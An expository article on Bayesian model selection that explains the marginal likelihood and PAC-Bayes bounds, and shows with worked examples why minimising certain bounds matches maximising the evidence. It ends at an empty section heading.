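# Marginal Likelihood, PAC-Bayes Bounds and Training Speed in Model Selection

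## What do the marginal likelihood and a generalisation bound measure?

Model selection means choosing among several statistical models that could all account for the same data. For example, polynomials of different degrees may pass close to the same points, and neural networks of different sizes may reach the same training error. The usual method is to hold back part of the data, fit every candidate to the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back part. This leaves less data for fitting, which is a problem when data are scarce, and it becomes unmanageable when a model has many settings to tune. Researchers are therefore interested in scores that need only the training data.

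The *marginal likelihood*, also called the evidence, is the probability that a model gives to the observed data before anyone fits its parameters. A *PAC-Bayes bound* is an upper limit, from statistical learning theory, on the average error of a fitted predictor on new data (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Although only the bound concerns new data, the two give the same ranking of models under certain conditions.

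Harold Jeffreys set out Bayesian model comparison in *Theory of Probability* in 1939 (Mattei, *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, 2019). MacKay introduced the method to neural-network researchers in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). PAC-Bayes theorems followed at the end of the 1990s, among them those McAllester proved for an arbitrary prior in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999).

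### Priors, posteriors and the evidence

MacKay pointed out that a more complex model can always fit the data better, so choosing the model with the lowest training error leads to an implausible model that has too many parameters and predicts poorly.

In the Bayesian alternative, a model consists of a likelihood and a prior. The model has parameters $w$, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. The *likelihood* $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of a dataset $D$ given the parameters $w$. The *prior* $p(w)$ is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value is before we see the data. The same formula with two different priors therefore makes two different models.

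Once the data are in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the distribution over parameters that takes the data into account. For a model $M$,

$$p(w \mid D, M) = \frac{p(D \mid w, M)\, p(w \mid M)}{p(D \mid M)}, \qquad p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid w, M)\, p(w \mid M)\, dw .$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood. It is an average of the likelihood over the prior, and it has a simple reading as an experiment: draw parameters at random from the prior, generate a dataset with them, and ask how probable it was that exactly the observed data would come out. (For continuous data it is a probability density.) People who fit a single model usually ignore this denominator, because it does not depend on $w$. In a comparison of models it is the term that matters. Applying Bayes' rule to the models themselves gives

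$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)} \cdot \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)},$$

and if the two models were equally plausible beforehand, the ratio of marginal likelihoods, known as the Bayes factor, decides between them.

### Why flexible models pay a price

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should not prefer a needlessly complex explanation to a simpler one. The marginal likelihood includes a version of it without an added penalty, because the probabilities a model gives to all possible datasets must add up to one.

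In an example from *Bayesian model choice*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, someone picks either a 10-sided or a million-sided die, rolls it and reports a 5. The probability of a 5 is one in ten with the small die and one in a million with the large one. Even if both dice were equally common, the odds would be 100,000 to 1 in favour of the small die. A 5 is as likely as any other result on the million-sided die, but each result is improbable because there are so many.

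Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give the same argument for curves. They compare a straight line through the origin, $f_1(x) = w_1 x$, with a polynomial of degree 100, $f_2(x) = w_1 x + w_2 x^2 + \dots + w_{100} x^{100}$, where every coefficient has a standard normal prior. If the data lie on such a line, both models contain it exactly, since the polynomial reduces to it when the other 99 coefficients are zero. But a random draw from the polynomial's prior almost never looks like a line. At $x = 2$ the height of the straight line has a prior standard deviation of 2, while the height of the polynomial has one of about $10^{30}$. The polynomial model spreads its probability over an enormous variety of datasets and gives very little to straight ones, so the straight-line model has a much higher marginal likelihood.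 If the data instead followed a sharp curve, the straight-line model would give them almost no probability and the polynomial would have the higher marginal likelihood.

MacKay quantifies the penalty. When the posterior has a single sharp peak, the marginal likelihood is roughly the model's maximum likelihood multiplied by an *Occam factor*, which is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the prior is uniform over a range of 100 units and the data narrow the parameter to a range of 1 unit, the Occam factor is 1/100. One can picture the model as 100 equally plausible submodels, of which the data have eliminated 99.

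This penalty depends on how widely the prior spreads probability over possible datasets, not on the number of parameters. The University of Edinburgh notes describe a regression built from a million very narrow bumps, which usually does worse than simpler models on well-behaved data. The narrow bumps let the curve oscillate wildly between neighbouring points. A model with many broad bumps and some regularisation (a restraint on the size of the coefficients) can predict reasonably from a few observations.

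### What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

To assess predictions on new data, we need a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. The loss here is the *negative log-likelihood*, $-\log p(d \mid w)$ for a data point $d$, with natural logarithms throughout. It is 0.69 when the predictor gave the outcome probability 0.5, and 4.6 when that probability was 0.01.

Suppose the $n$ training points $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are independent draws from one unknown distribution $P$, an assumption that statisticians abbreviate to "i.i.d.", and that new data will come from $P$ as well. Two averages of the loss then matter:

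$$\hat R(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(d_i \mid w), \qquad R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P}\big[-\log p(d \mid w)\big].$$

The *empirical risk* $\hat R(w)$ is the average loss on the training data. The *generalisation risk* $R(w)$ is the expected loss on a new point drawn from $P$. We can't compute the generalisation risk because we don't know $P$.

For a single parameter setting chosen before the data arrive, the two risks are probably close. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from this case. If the loss always lies between 0 and $C$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

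$$R(w) \le \hat R(w) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The probability here is over the random sampling of the training data. With $\delta = 0.05$, if one repeatedly drew training sets from $P$, the inequality would hold for at least 95% of them in the long run. This statement is frequentist and assigns no probability to any value of $w$.

The inequality no longer holds as stated if $w$ is chosen because it has the lowest training loss, since that search tends to find lucky fits. With a finite list of $K$ candidates, replacing $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(K/\delta)$ corrects for this. Alquier gives an example with 100 classifiers, a sample of 1,000 and a best observed error rate of 26%, where the true error rate is guaranteed to be at most 32.2% at the 95% level. But a model with a continuous parameter has infinitely many candidates, so $\log K$ is infinite.

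PAC-Bayes theory gets around this by bounding the risk of a distribution $q$ over parameters instead of a single setting. In place of $\log K$ stands the *KL divergence* of $q$ from the prior $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\, dw ,$$

a measure of how far $q$ has moved away from $p$. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The count of candidates survives as a special case: with a uniform prior over $K$ settings and a $q$ that puts everything on one of them, the divergence is exactly $\log K$. One of the simplest bounds of this type, which Alquier takes from the statistician Olivier Catoni, reads as follows. Fix a prior $p$ and a number $\lambda > 0$ before seeing the data. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every distribution $q$ at once,

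$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[R(w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\hat R(w)] + \frac{\lambda C^2}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log(1/\delta)}{\lambda} .$$

The bound is useful in practice mostly because it holds "for every distribution $q$ at once". A user can therefore study the data, choose any $q$ by any method, and still rely on the inequality. PAC-Bayes researchers call $q$ a posterior whether or not it came from Bayes' rule. The user doesn't have to believe the prior either, because McAllester's theorems hold for an arbitrary prior and any i.i.d. source of data. A badly chosen prior makes the divergence large, which weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

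The prior $p$ cannot be chosen after seeing the training data. Otherwise, one could set $p$ equal to $q$ after fitting, the divergence would vanish, and even a badly overfitted predictor would get a low bound. Lotfi and colleagues stress this point because practitioners routinely tune priors on the training data. Another problem is that the negative log-likelihood can grow without limit, so no finite $C$ exists in general, and applying such a theorem to it requires further assumptions.

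### One draw or an average

The left-hand side of the bound is the expected loss of a slightly odd procedure, the *Gibbs predictor*: draw one parameter setting at random from the posterior and predict with that. Bayesians normally do something else. They average the predictions of all parameter settings, each weighted by its posterior probability,

$$p(d^* \mid D, M) = \int p(d^* \mid w)\, p(w \mid D, M)\, dw ,$$

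where $d^*$ is a new data point. This is the posterior predictive distribution, or *Bayesian model average*. (Some authors, Mattei among them, keep that name for an average over several models; here it means an average over the parameters of one.)

The Gibbs predictor and the Bayesian model average can perform very differently. Suppose the posterior puts half its weight on each of two settings, which give the observed outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Under the negative log-likelihood, the Gibbs predictor has an expected loss of 1.20, while the model average gives the outcome probability 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Because $-\log$ is convex, the average's loss is never higher than the Gibbs predictor's expected loss, so an upper bound for the Gibbs predictor also holds for the average, though it may be very loose. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) note in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian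 Inference* that, in classification, a weighted majority vote may make no errors while the Gibbs predictor drawn from the same weights is wrong almost half the time. A standard PAC-Bayes bound is therefore a guarantee about a predictor that most Bayesians do not use, and it may not reflect much of the improvement they get from averaging.

### Two questions that can come apart

The marginal likelihood is exactly the probability of the data under the prior. A PAC-Bayes bound gives a conservative estimate of how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source. Lotfi and colleagues argue that people who select models by marginal likelihood usually want to know how well a model will predict, and are therefore using the wrong quantity.

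Their argument rests on cases where data rapidly narrow down a broad prior. If a prior covers a great many solutions and a few observations rule out nearly all of them, the marginal likelihood is poor, because most of the prior's probability was on datasets that did not occur. The posterior may still be excellent, because it concentrates on the few solutions that work. A competing prior that favours mediocre solutions can have a higher marginal likelihood but give worse predictions.

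A model can also have a high marginal likelihood and generalise badly. MacKay discusses the physicist E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, under which the observed data were certain to occur. No model can have a higher marginal likelihood, but this one is useless for explaining anything else. MacKay replies that there is one such hypothesis for every possible dataset, so each deserves a tiny prior probability. This reply is sound for someone who assigns prior probabilities to models, but it is less helpful to someone who ranks them by marginal likelihood alone.

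In some cases only the prior matters. Early in the twentieth century, astronomers had several explanations for the irregular orbit of Mercury, including general relativity. They wanted to know which theory made the observed orbit most probable, which is a comparison of marginal likelihoods. Nobody wanted to adjust the theories to the orbit first and then compare their forecasts. Even where prediction is the aim, the two criteria may agree in practice. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, reported a good correlation between the evidence and generalisation for models well matched to the problem. The thought experiments show that the two criteria can rank models differently, but only experiments can settle how often they do so among models that anyone would seriously compare.

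### A two-point example

One small example is enough to put numbers on all of this. An unknown quantity $w$ produces observations

$$y_i = w + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, 1), \qquad w \sim \mathcal N(0, t),$$

where the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and $t$ is the variance of the prior. This is the one-parameter case of the Bayesian linear regression that Germain and colleagues analyse. There are two observations, and both equal 2, so $y = (2, 2)$. The two models to compare differ only in their prior: a narrow one with $t = 1$ and a diffuse one with $t = 100$.

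The likelihood is the same function of $w$ in both models, $p(y \mid w) = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(2 - w)^2}$, and it reaches its maximum of about 0.159 at $w = 2$, so the best fit does not help in choosing between them. The diffuse prior has a lower density at $w = 2$ than the narrow prior, 0.039 against 0.054, because its probability extends over a range ten times as wide. This holds even though 2 is only a fifth of a standard deviation from the centre of the diffuse prior and two standard deviations from the centre of the narrow one.

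For predictions, the loss of a setting $w$ on an observation $y_i$ is $\frac12 \log 2\pi + \frac12 (y_i - w)^2$. If future observations come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, the generalisation risk is

$$R(w) = \tfrac12 \log 2\pi + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (w - \mu)^2 .$$

The marginal likelihood of either model depends only on $t$ and the two observations, whereas the generalisation risk depends on $\mu$. Both observations are 2, which is evidence about $\mu$ but does not determine it.

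## Why does the best PAC-Bayes bound go with the highest marginal likelihood?

Germain and colleagues proved the link between PAC-Bayes bounds and marginal likelihood in 2016. They took the negative log-likelihood as the loss and set $\lambda$ equal to the number of data points. With those choices, the lowest value of certain PAC-Bayes bounds for a model depends on the data only through the model's marginal likelihood, and it falls as the marginal likelihood rises. The proof uses two standard inequalities and relies mostly on the first.

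### Two inequalities give the bound

The first inequality relates an average under $q$ to an average under the prior $p$. Take any function $\phi(w)$ of the parameters and reweight the prior by $e^{\phi(w)}$:

$$p_\phi(w) = \frac{p(w)\, e^{\phi(w)}}{Z_\phi}, \qquad Z_\phi = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[e^{\phi(w)}\big],$$

where $Z_\phi$ has to be finite. Writing out the KL divergence of $q$ from this reweighted prior gives

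$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\phi) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\phi(w)] + \log Z_\phi .$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\phi(w)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[e^{\phi(w)}\big],$$

with equality only if $q = p_\phi$. This is the Donsker–Varadhan *change of measure*. The left-hand side is an average under a distribution that the user may pick after seeing the data, which makes it hard to control. The last term on the right is an average under the prior, which the user had to fix beforehand. Moving from one to the other costs the KL divergence.

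Now let $\phi(w) = \lambda\,(R(w) - \hat R(w))$, which is $\lambda$ times the amount by which the training loss understates the risk. The inequality becomes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[R(w) - \hat R(w)\big] \le \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log \zeta(D), \qquad \zeta(D) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[e^{\lambda (R(w) - \hat R(w))}\big].$$

Nobody can compute $\zeta(D)$, because it contains the unknown risk. But it is a positive random quantity that varies with the training set, and this is enough for Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. (For the same reason, at most one household in ten can earn more than ten times the average income.) With probability at least $1 - \delta$, then, $\zeta(D)$ is no larger than its mean over datasets divided by $\delta$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

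$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[R(w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\hat R(w)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \Psi(\lambda, n)\Big],$$

$$\Psi(\lambda, n) = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\, \mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[e^{\lambda (R(w) - \hat R'(w))}\big],$$

where $\hat R'$ is the empirical risk on a fresh dataset $D'$ of the same size. Germain and colleagues take this theorem from Pierre Alquier, James Ridgway and Nicolas Chopin, and prove it in the way just described.

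The proof also shows why a PAC-Bayes bound holds for every $q$ at once and why the prior must be independent of the training data. It applies Markov's inequality only once, to $\zeta(D)$, which does not contain $q$, so the same high-probability event covers every $q$. It also averages over datasets separately for each $w$, which is not valid if the prior weight on $w$ depends on the dataset.

If the data points are independent and the loss lies between 0 and $C$, Hoeffding's lemma shows that $\Psi(\lambda, n)$ is at most $\lambda^2 C^2 / 8n$, which gives the bound that Alquier credits to Catoni. Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019) state it with this constant in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*; the constant in Germain and colleagues' version is four times as large. The size of $\Psi$ does not matter for the argument here, as long as $\Psi$ does not depend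 on $q$.

### The distribution that minimises the bound

Once the data are in, the user can choose $q$ to make the bound as low as possible. Only two terms respond to this choice, so the task is to minimise

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\hat R(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is lowest if $q$ concentrates on the settings that fit the training data best. The second is lowest if $q$ stays at the prior. To find the best compromise one could use the calculus of variations, but the identity behind the change of measure already contains the answer. Setting $\phi(w) = -\lambda \hat R(w)$ and rearranging gives

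$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\hat R(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[e^{-\lambda \hat R(w)}\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*),$$

$$q^*(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{-\lambda \hat R(w)} .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero only if $q = q^*$. So $q^*$ is the unique minimiser, and the first term is the minimum value.

The distribution $q^*$ is the *Gibbs posterior*. It is proportional to the prior times a factor that shrinks exponentially with the training loss of each parameter setting. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, $q^*$ is almost the prior. If $\lambda$ is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the settings with the lowest training loss. Shalaeva and colleagues call $\lambda$ a temperature, although it corresponds to the inverse temperature in statistical physics, where a state's probability shrinks exponentially with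 its energy.

Other PAC-Bayes bounds have minimisers of the same form but with a different exponent. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, studied the bound

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\hat R(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log(1/\delta) + \log n + 2}{2n - 1}}$$

for losses between 0 and 1, and showed that for a finite set of candidates the best $q$ is again a Gibbs distribution. In place of $\lambda$, however, it has

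$$\beta = 2\sqrt{(2n-1)\big(\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log(1/\delta) + \log n + 2\big)},$$

which contains the KL divergence of the very distribution one is looking for. McAllester warns that several values of $\beta$ can satisfy this equation without being optimal. With 1,000 data points, $\delta = 0.05$ and a divergence of 10, the exponent is about 418, so the training data count for less than half of what they would if $\lambda$ were equal to $n$. The next step needs $\lambda = n$ exactly, and it therefore works for bounds in which the KL divergence stands outside a square root. Lotfi and colleagues identify this difference in the complexity penalty as what separates the log marginal likelihood from McAllester's bound.

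### Bayes' rule as the solution

So far the loss could have been almost anything. Now let it be the negative log-likelihood. The empirical risk is then $\hat R(w) = -\frac{1}{n} \log p(D \mid w)$, which is the same as

$$e^{-n \hat R(w)} = p(D \mid w).$$

With $\lambda = n$, the exponential factor in the Gibbs posterior is simply the likelihood, and

$$q^*(w) = \frac{p(w)\, p(D \mid w)}{\int p(w')\, p(D \mid w')\, dw'} = p(w \mid D, M).$$

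This is Bayes' rule. The constant that normalises the Gibbs posterior is the marginal likelihood $p(D \mid M)$, or $Z$ for short. Since the minimum of the objective was minus the logarithm of that constant,

$$n\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q^*}[\hat R(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) = -\log Z .$$

Minimizing the PAC-Bayes bound on the Gibbs predictor's risk gives the same distribution over predictors as Bayes' rule.

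The identity splits minus the log marginal likelihood into a fit term, the total training loss averaged over the posterior, and a complexity term, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. Germain and colleagues offer this as another explanation of the Occam's razor in the marginal likelihood, and it agrees with MacKay's. In his example, the data narrow a parameter's range from 100 units to 1. The KL divergence between the two uniform distributions is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, which is minus the logarithm of the Occam factor. MacKay's formula is an approximation, but the identity is exact for a posterior of any shape, provided that the fit is averaged over the posterior rather than measured at the best parameter setting.

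Germain and colleagues summarise the result by saying that minimising the PAC-Bayes bound is equivalent to maximising the marginal likelihood. The maximisation is over models, each already with its own best $q$. For a single model with a fixed prior, the marginal likelihood $Z$ is one number, so there is nothing to maximise. Minimising over $q$ gives the posterior, where the objective equals $-\log Z$.

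### The identity on two observations

The two-point example, with both observations equal to 2 and a normal prior of variance $t$ on $w$, is small enough to check this by hand. For $t = 1$ the posterior is normal with mean $4/3$ and variance $1/3$. The fit term is

$$\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\Big[2\big(2 - \tfrac43\big)^2 + 2 \cdot \tfrac13\Big] = 1.8379 + 0.7778 = 2.6157,$$

and the KL divergence between the two normal distributions is

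$$\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac13 + \tfrac{16}{9} - 1 + \log 3\Big] = 1.1049 .$$

They add up to 3.7205 (the last digit reflects rounding). The marginal likelihood can also be found directly, without any posterior. Under this model the two observations are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 2 and covariance 1, and minus the log of their density at $(2, 2)$ is

$$\log 2\pi + \tfrac12 \log 3 + \tfrac43 = 3.7205 .$$

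Other choices of $q$ do worse, and the diffuse prior with $t = 100$ has a different balance between the two terms:

| Prior variance $t$ | Choice of $q$ | Fit term | KL from prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the prior itself | 6.8379 | 0 | 6.8379 |
| 1 | posterior, shifted to the best fit $w = 2$ | 2.1712 | 2.2160 | 4.3872 |
| 1 | posterior | 2.6157 | 1.1049 | 3.7205 |
| 100 | posterior | 2.3355 | 2.1739 | 4.5094 |

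Shifting the posterior to centre on the best fit improves the first term by 0.44 but increases the divergence term by 1.11. The sum then exceeds its minimum by 0.667, which equals the KL divergence of the shifted distribution from the true posterior, as the identity implies.

The diffuse prior lets the posterior centre almost exactly on the data, so its fit term is lower than the narrow prior's. But the diffuse prior's KL divergence is nearly twice as large, because the posterior is concentrated in a much smaller part of the prior's range, and this outweighs the better fit. The marginal likelihoods are 0.0242 for the narrow prior and 0.0110 for the diffuse one, a Bayes factor of 2.2. The table confirms the algebra, but any claim that the narrow prior will predict better depends on the bound, which needs further assumptions for an unbounded loss like this one.

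### The bound as a function of the marginal likelihood

Since the best $q$ turns the objective into $-\log Z$, one can write a PAC-Bayes bound with the marginal likelihood in it and no KL divergence at all. Germain and colleagues do this first for another theorem of Catoni's. It applies to losses between 0 and 1, and states that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[R(w)] \le \frac{1}{1 - e^{-\beta}}\Big[1 - \exp\Big(-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\hat R(w)] - \tfrac1n\big(\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log\tfrac1\delta\big)\Big)\Big].$$

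Here $\beta$ is a positive number fixed in advance. If the negative log-likelihood always lies between two limits $a$ and $b$, one can rescale it to the range from 0 to 1 and set $\beta = b - a$. The exponent then contains the familiar sum $n\,\mathbb{E}_q[\hat R] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, divided by $n$. Putting in the posterior and replacing the sum with $-\log Z$ gives their Corollary 2:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D, M)}[R(w)] \;\le\; a + \frac{b - a}{1 - e^{a - b}}\Big[1 - e^{a} \sqrt[n]{Z\delta}\Big].$$

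For fixed $a$, $b$, $n$ and $\delta$, the right-hand side depends only on $Z$, and a larger $Z$ always gives a lower bound. The $n$-th root of $Z$ is the geometric mean probability per observation that the model gives to the data.

Suppose the outcomes are binary and every parameter setting predicts them with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so that $a = 0.105$ and $b = 2.303$. With 100 data points and $\delta = 0.05$, a model with a marginal likelihood of $0.7^{100}$ gets a bound of 0.71, and a model with $0.6^{100}$ gets 0.98. The model with the higher marginal likelihood gets the lower bound, but both bounds are higher than 0.69, the loss from assigning probability 0.5 to every outcome. The equivalence concerns the ranking of models, and a bound can rank them while being too loose to guarantee that any of them predicts well.

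### Choosing among several models

A single bound's guarantee does not cover model selection, because a user who picks the lowest of $L$ bounds may pick one that failed. As with a finite list of predictors, we can give each model's bound a failure probability of $\delta / L$, so that all $L$ bounds hold together with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

Corollary 6 of Germain and colleagues applies this to a version of the theorem for unbounded losses. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for all models $M_1, \dots, M_L$ at once,

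$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D, M_i)}[R(w)] \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{2(1 - c)} - \frac1n \log\Big(Z_i\, \frac{\delta}{L}\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the marginal likelihood of model $i$, and the constants $s^2$ and $c$, which the corollary takes to be the same for every model, limit how widely the loss can vary. The model with the highest marginal likelihood has the lowest bound. This is the equivalence in the form that matters for model selection: the Bayesian who ranks models by evidence and the frequentist who ranks them by this bound choose the same one.

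Comparing $L$ models raises each bound by $\log L$ divided by the number of data points. This increase is usually small. With 1,000 models and 1,000 data points, it is 0.007. It is the same for every model, so it does not affect the ranking. If the user instead gives the models unequal prior probabilities $\pi_i$ and divides $\delta$ among them in proportion, $\delta / L$ becomes $\delta \pi_i$, and the model with the highest posterior probability has the lowest bound.

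The $\log L$ term puts a number on MacKay's reply to the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, under which the observed data were certain. For 100 coin tosses there are $2^{100}$ such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence. The one that matches the data has a marginal likelihood of 1, so $-\log Z$ is zero. But $\log L$ is 69.3, or 0.69 per toss, which is precisely the loss of someone who treats every toss as fifty-fifty. All the apparent advantage has gone into paying for the list. (The corollary itself would not apply here, because a Sure Thing hypothesis has an infinite loss whenever it is wrong.)

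### Averaging over the models

Instead of picking one model, a Bayesian can keep them all. Let the prior first choose one of the $L$ models, each with probability $1/L$, and then draw parameters from that model's own prior. This makes a single large model, whose marginal likelihood is the mean of the individual ones. The bound for one model then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(w)] \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{2(1 - c)} - \frac1n \log\Big(\frac{\delta}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} Z_i\Big),$$

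where the expectation draws a model with probability proportional to its marginal likelihood, and then parameters from that model's posterior. Compared with Corollary 6, the sum of the marginal likelihoods has taken the place of the largest. A sum of positive numbers exceeds its largest term, so the bound is tighter.

Selecting one model means using a $q$ that puts all its weight on that model, and the divergence of this $q$ from the uniform distribution is $\log L$. This $q$ is allowed but generally not the best. The gain from averaging ranges from zero, when one model dominates, to $(\log L)/n$, when all models have the same marginal likelihood.

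For the two priors in the small example, selecting the narrow one gives $-\log(0.0242 / 2) = 4.41$, while keeping both, with weights 0.69 and 0.31, gives $-\log\big((0.0242 + 0.0110)/2\big) = 4.04$. Dividing the difference by the two observations shows that the bound falls by 0.19.

Germain and colleagues read this as support for the Bayesian view that averaging performs best, but the support is limited because the left-hand side is a weighted average of the individual models' risks, which can never be lower than the risk of the best model. Averaging tightens the guarantee because it avoids relying on the choice of a single model, but the predictor can still be worse than the model that selection would have picked. An improvement in prediction has to come from combining the models' predicted probabilities, as the Bayesian model average does, and the bound covers that average only through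 the inequality relating it to the Gibbs predictor.

McAllester encountered the same limit in 2003. He cites speech recognition, where combining simple and complex language models works much better than selecting one, and says that averaging should intuitively also beat a random draw from the posterior. He could not prove a better guarantee for averaging and left the question open, and even a tight bound on random draws does not answer it.

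### Polynomials fitted to a noisy sine

To illustrate the identity, Germain and colleagues repeated an experiment from Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. They generated 15 points from a sine curve, with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$ and normal noise of variance 1/4. They fitted polynomials of degrees 1 to 7 by Bayesian linear regression. Every coefficient had a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 200, and the models assumed a noise variance of 1/2, twice the true value.

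The marginal likelihood was highest for degree 3, which Bishop describes as "the simplest model which gives a good explanation for the observed data". A cubic is a natural choice because a full period of a sine has one peak and one trough, and a quadratic has only one turning point.

The two terms of the identity explain this choice. The KL divergence rose with every added degree, from 1 to 7. Each new coefficient starts with a prior standard deviation of about 14, and because it multiplies a high power of $x$, the data narrow it to a tiny part of that range. The fit term fell sharply between degrees 2 and 3 and only slightly after that. With each added degree up to 3, the fit term fell by more than the divergence rose, but from degree 4 on it fell by less.

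Germain and colleagues also estimated the generalisation risk of each posterior on a test set of 1,000 new points. The risk tended to rise from degree 4 onwards, so in this case choosing the degree with the highest marginal likelihood gave about the right model.

Only the test-set curve in this experiment could have turned out differently. The fit and the divergence add up to minus the log marginal likelihood on any dataset, because the relation is algebraic. The experiment uses a single sample of 15 points from a problem that a textbook author chose because it illustrates the Occam effect well, so it provides little evidence about how often the marginal likelihood picks the best predictor. One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Germain and colleagues found the experiments slightly inadequate and suggested using real datasets.

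### Who had seen the connection before

Much of this had been published in pieces by 2016. The earliest piece is in McAllester's 1998 conference paper, which presented two relevant bounds on classifiers' error rates. One covers a countable list of classifiers, with a penalty of $\log(1/p)$ for a classifier of prior probability $p$. The other covers a classifier drawn at random from a set $U$, with probabilities proportional to the prior.

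If $U$ contains exactly the classifiers that make no mistakes on the training set, the second bound depends on the marginal likelihood. Each classifier gives the observed labels a probability of 1 or 0, so the marginal likelihood is the prior probability of $U$. The Bayesian posterior is the prior restricted to $U$, the training loss is zero, and the KL divergence is $\log(1/p(U))$. If one classifier in a million drawn from the prior fits all the labels, the divergence is 13.8. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives a tighter form of this bound, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) calls it the marginal-likelihood version of the PAC-Bayes bound. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) uses a lemma from the 1998 paper to bound the error of almost every single draw from the posterior,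 whereas most PAC-Bayes bounds cover only the average over draws. The 1998 bound doesn't allow for noisy labels or likelihoods other than 0 or 1, and McAllester extended it to arbitrary posteriors only in the later papers.

The next contributions came from work on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions that can serve as priors. In *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Seeger (2002) applied McAllester's theorem to Gaussian process classifiers and simplified its proof. In the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Gaussian Process Models*, Seeger (2003) remarked that the log marginal likelihood involves a trade-off similar to the one in the PAC-Bayes theorem. The thesis dealt with classification error and used a different variant of the bound, so the resemblance was not yet an equality.

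Two papers from 2006 came closer. Tong Zhang studied a family of information-theoretic bounds for randomised predictors and found that the Gibbs posterior minimises them, and that it becomes the Bayesian posterior when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. But according to Germain and colleagues, he did not connect this to the marginal likelihood, and his bounds did not apply directly to the generalisation risk. Banerjee's *On Bayesian Bounds* showed that one "compression lemma", equivalent to the change-of-measure inequality, yields both PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds on the log loss of a Bayesian who predicts data points one after another. The second kind of bound also contains the divergence between posterior and prior, but it limits only the loss on the observed sequence and gives no guarantee for new data. Banerjee did not discuss model selection.

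Peter Grünwald wrote down the identity for a different purpose in *The Safe Bayesian* (2012), building on Zhang's work. Bayesian inference can perform poorly if none of the parameter settings describes the data correctly, and Grünwald proposed to protect against this by adjusting a learning rate, which corresponds to $\lambda / n$ here. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses a rate of 1. Grünwald did not compute explicit bounds on the generalisation risk, which require controlling the term $\Psi$.

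Germain and colleagues, who are also the source for most of this history, supplied those bounds and the corollaries on selecting and averaging models. Their reviewers disagreed about how new this was. One called the paper the first theoretically complete demonstration of a long-conjectured link, and another saw a new point of view that used well-known ideas. Both descriptions are fair, because the identity was already known and takes three lines to derive, but its use as a guarantee about new data depends on $\Psi$, which can be infinite for the negative log-likelihood.

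## What does the equivalence assume, and how tight are its bounds?

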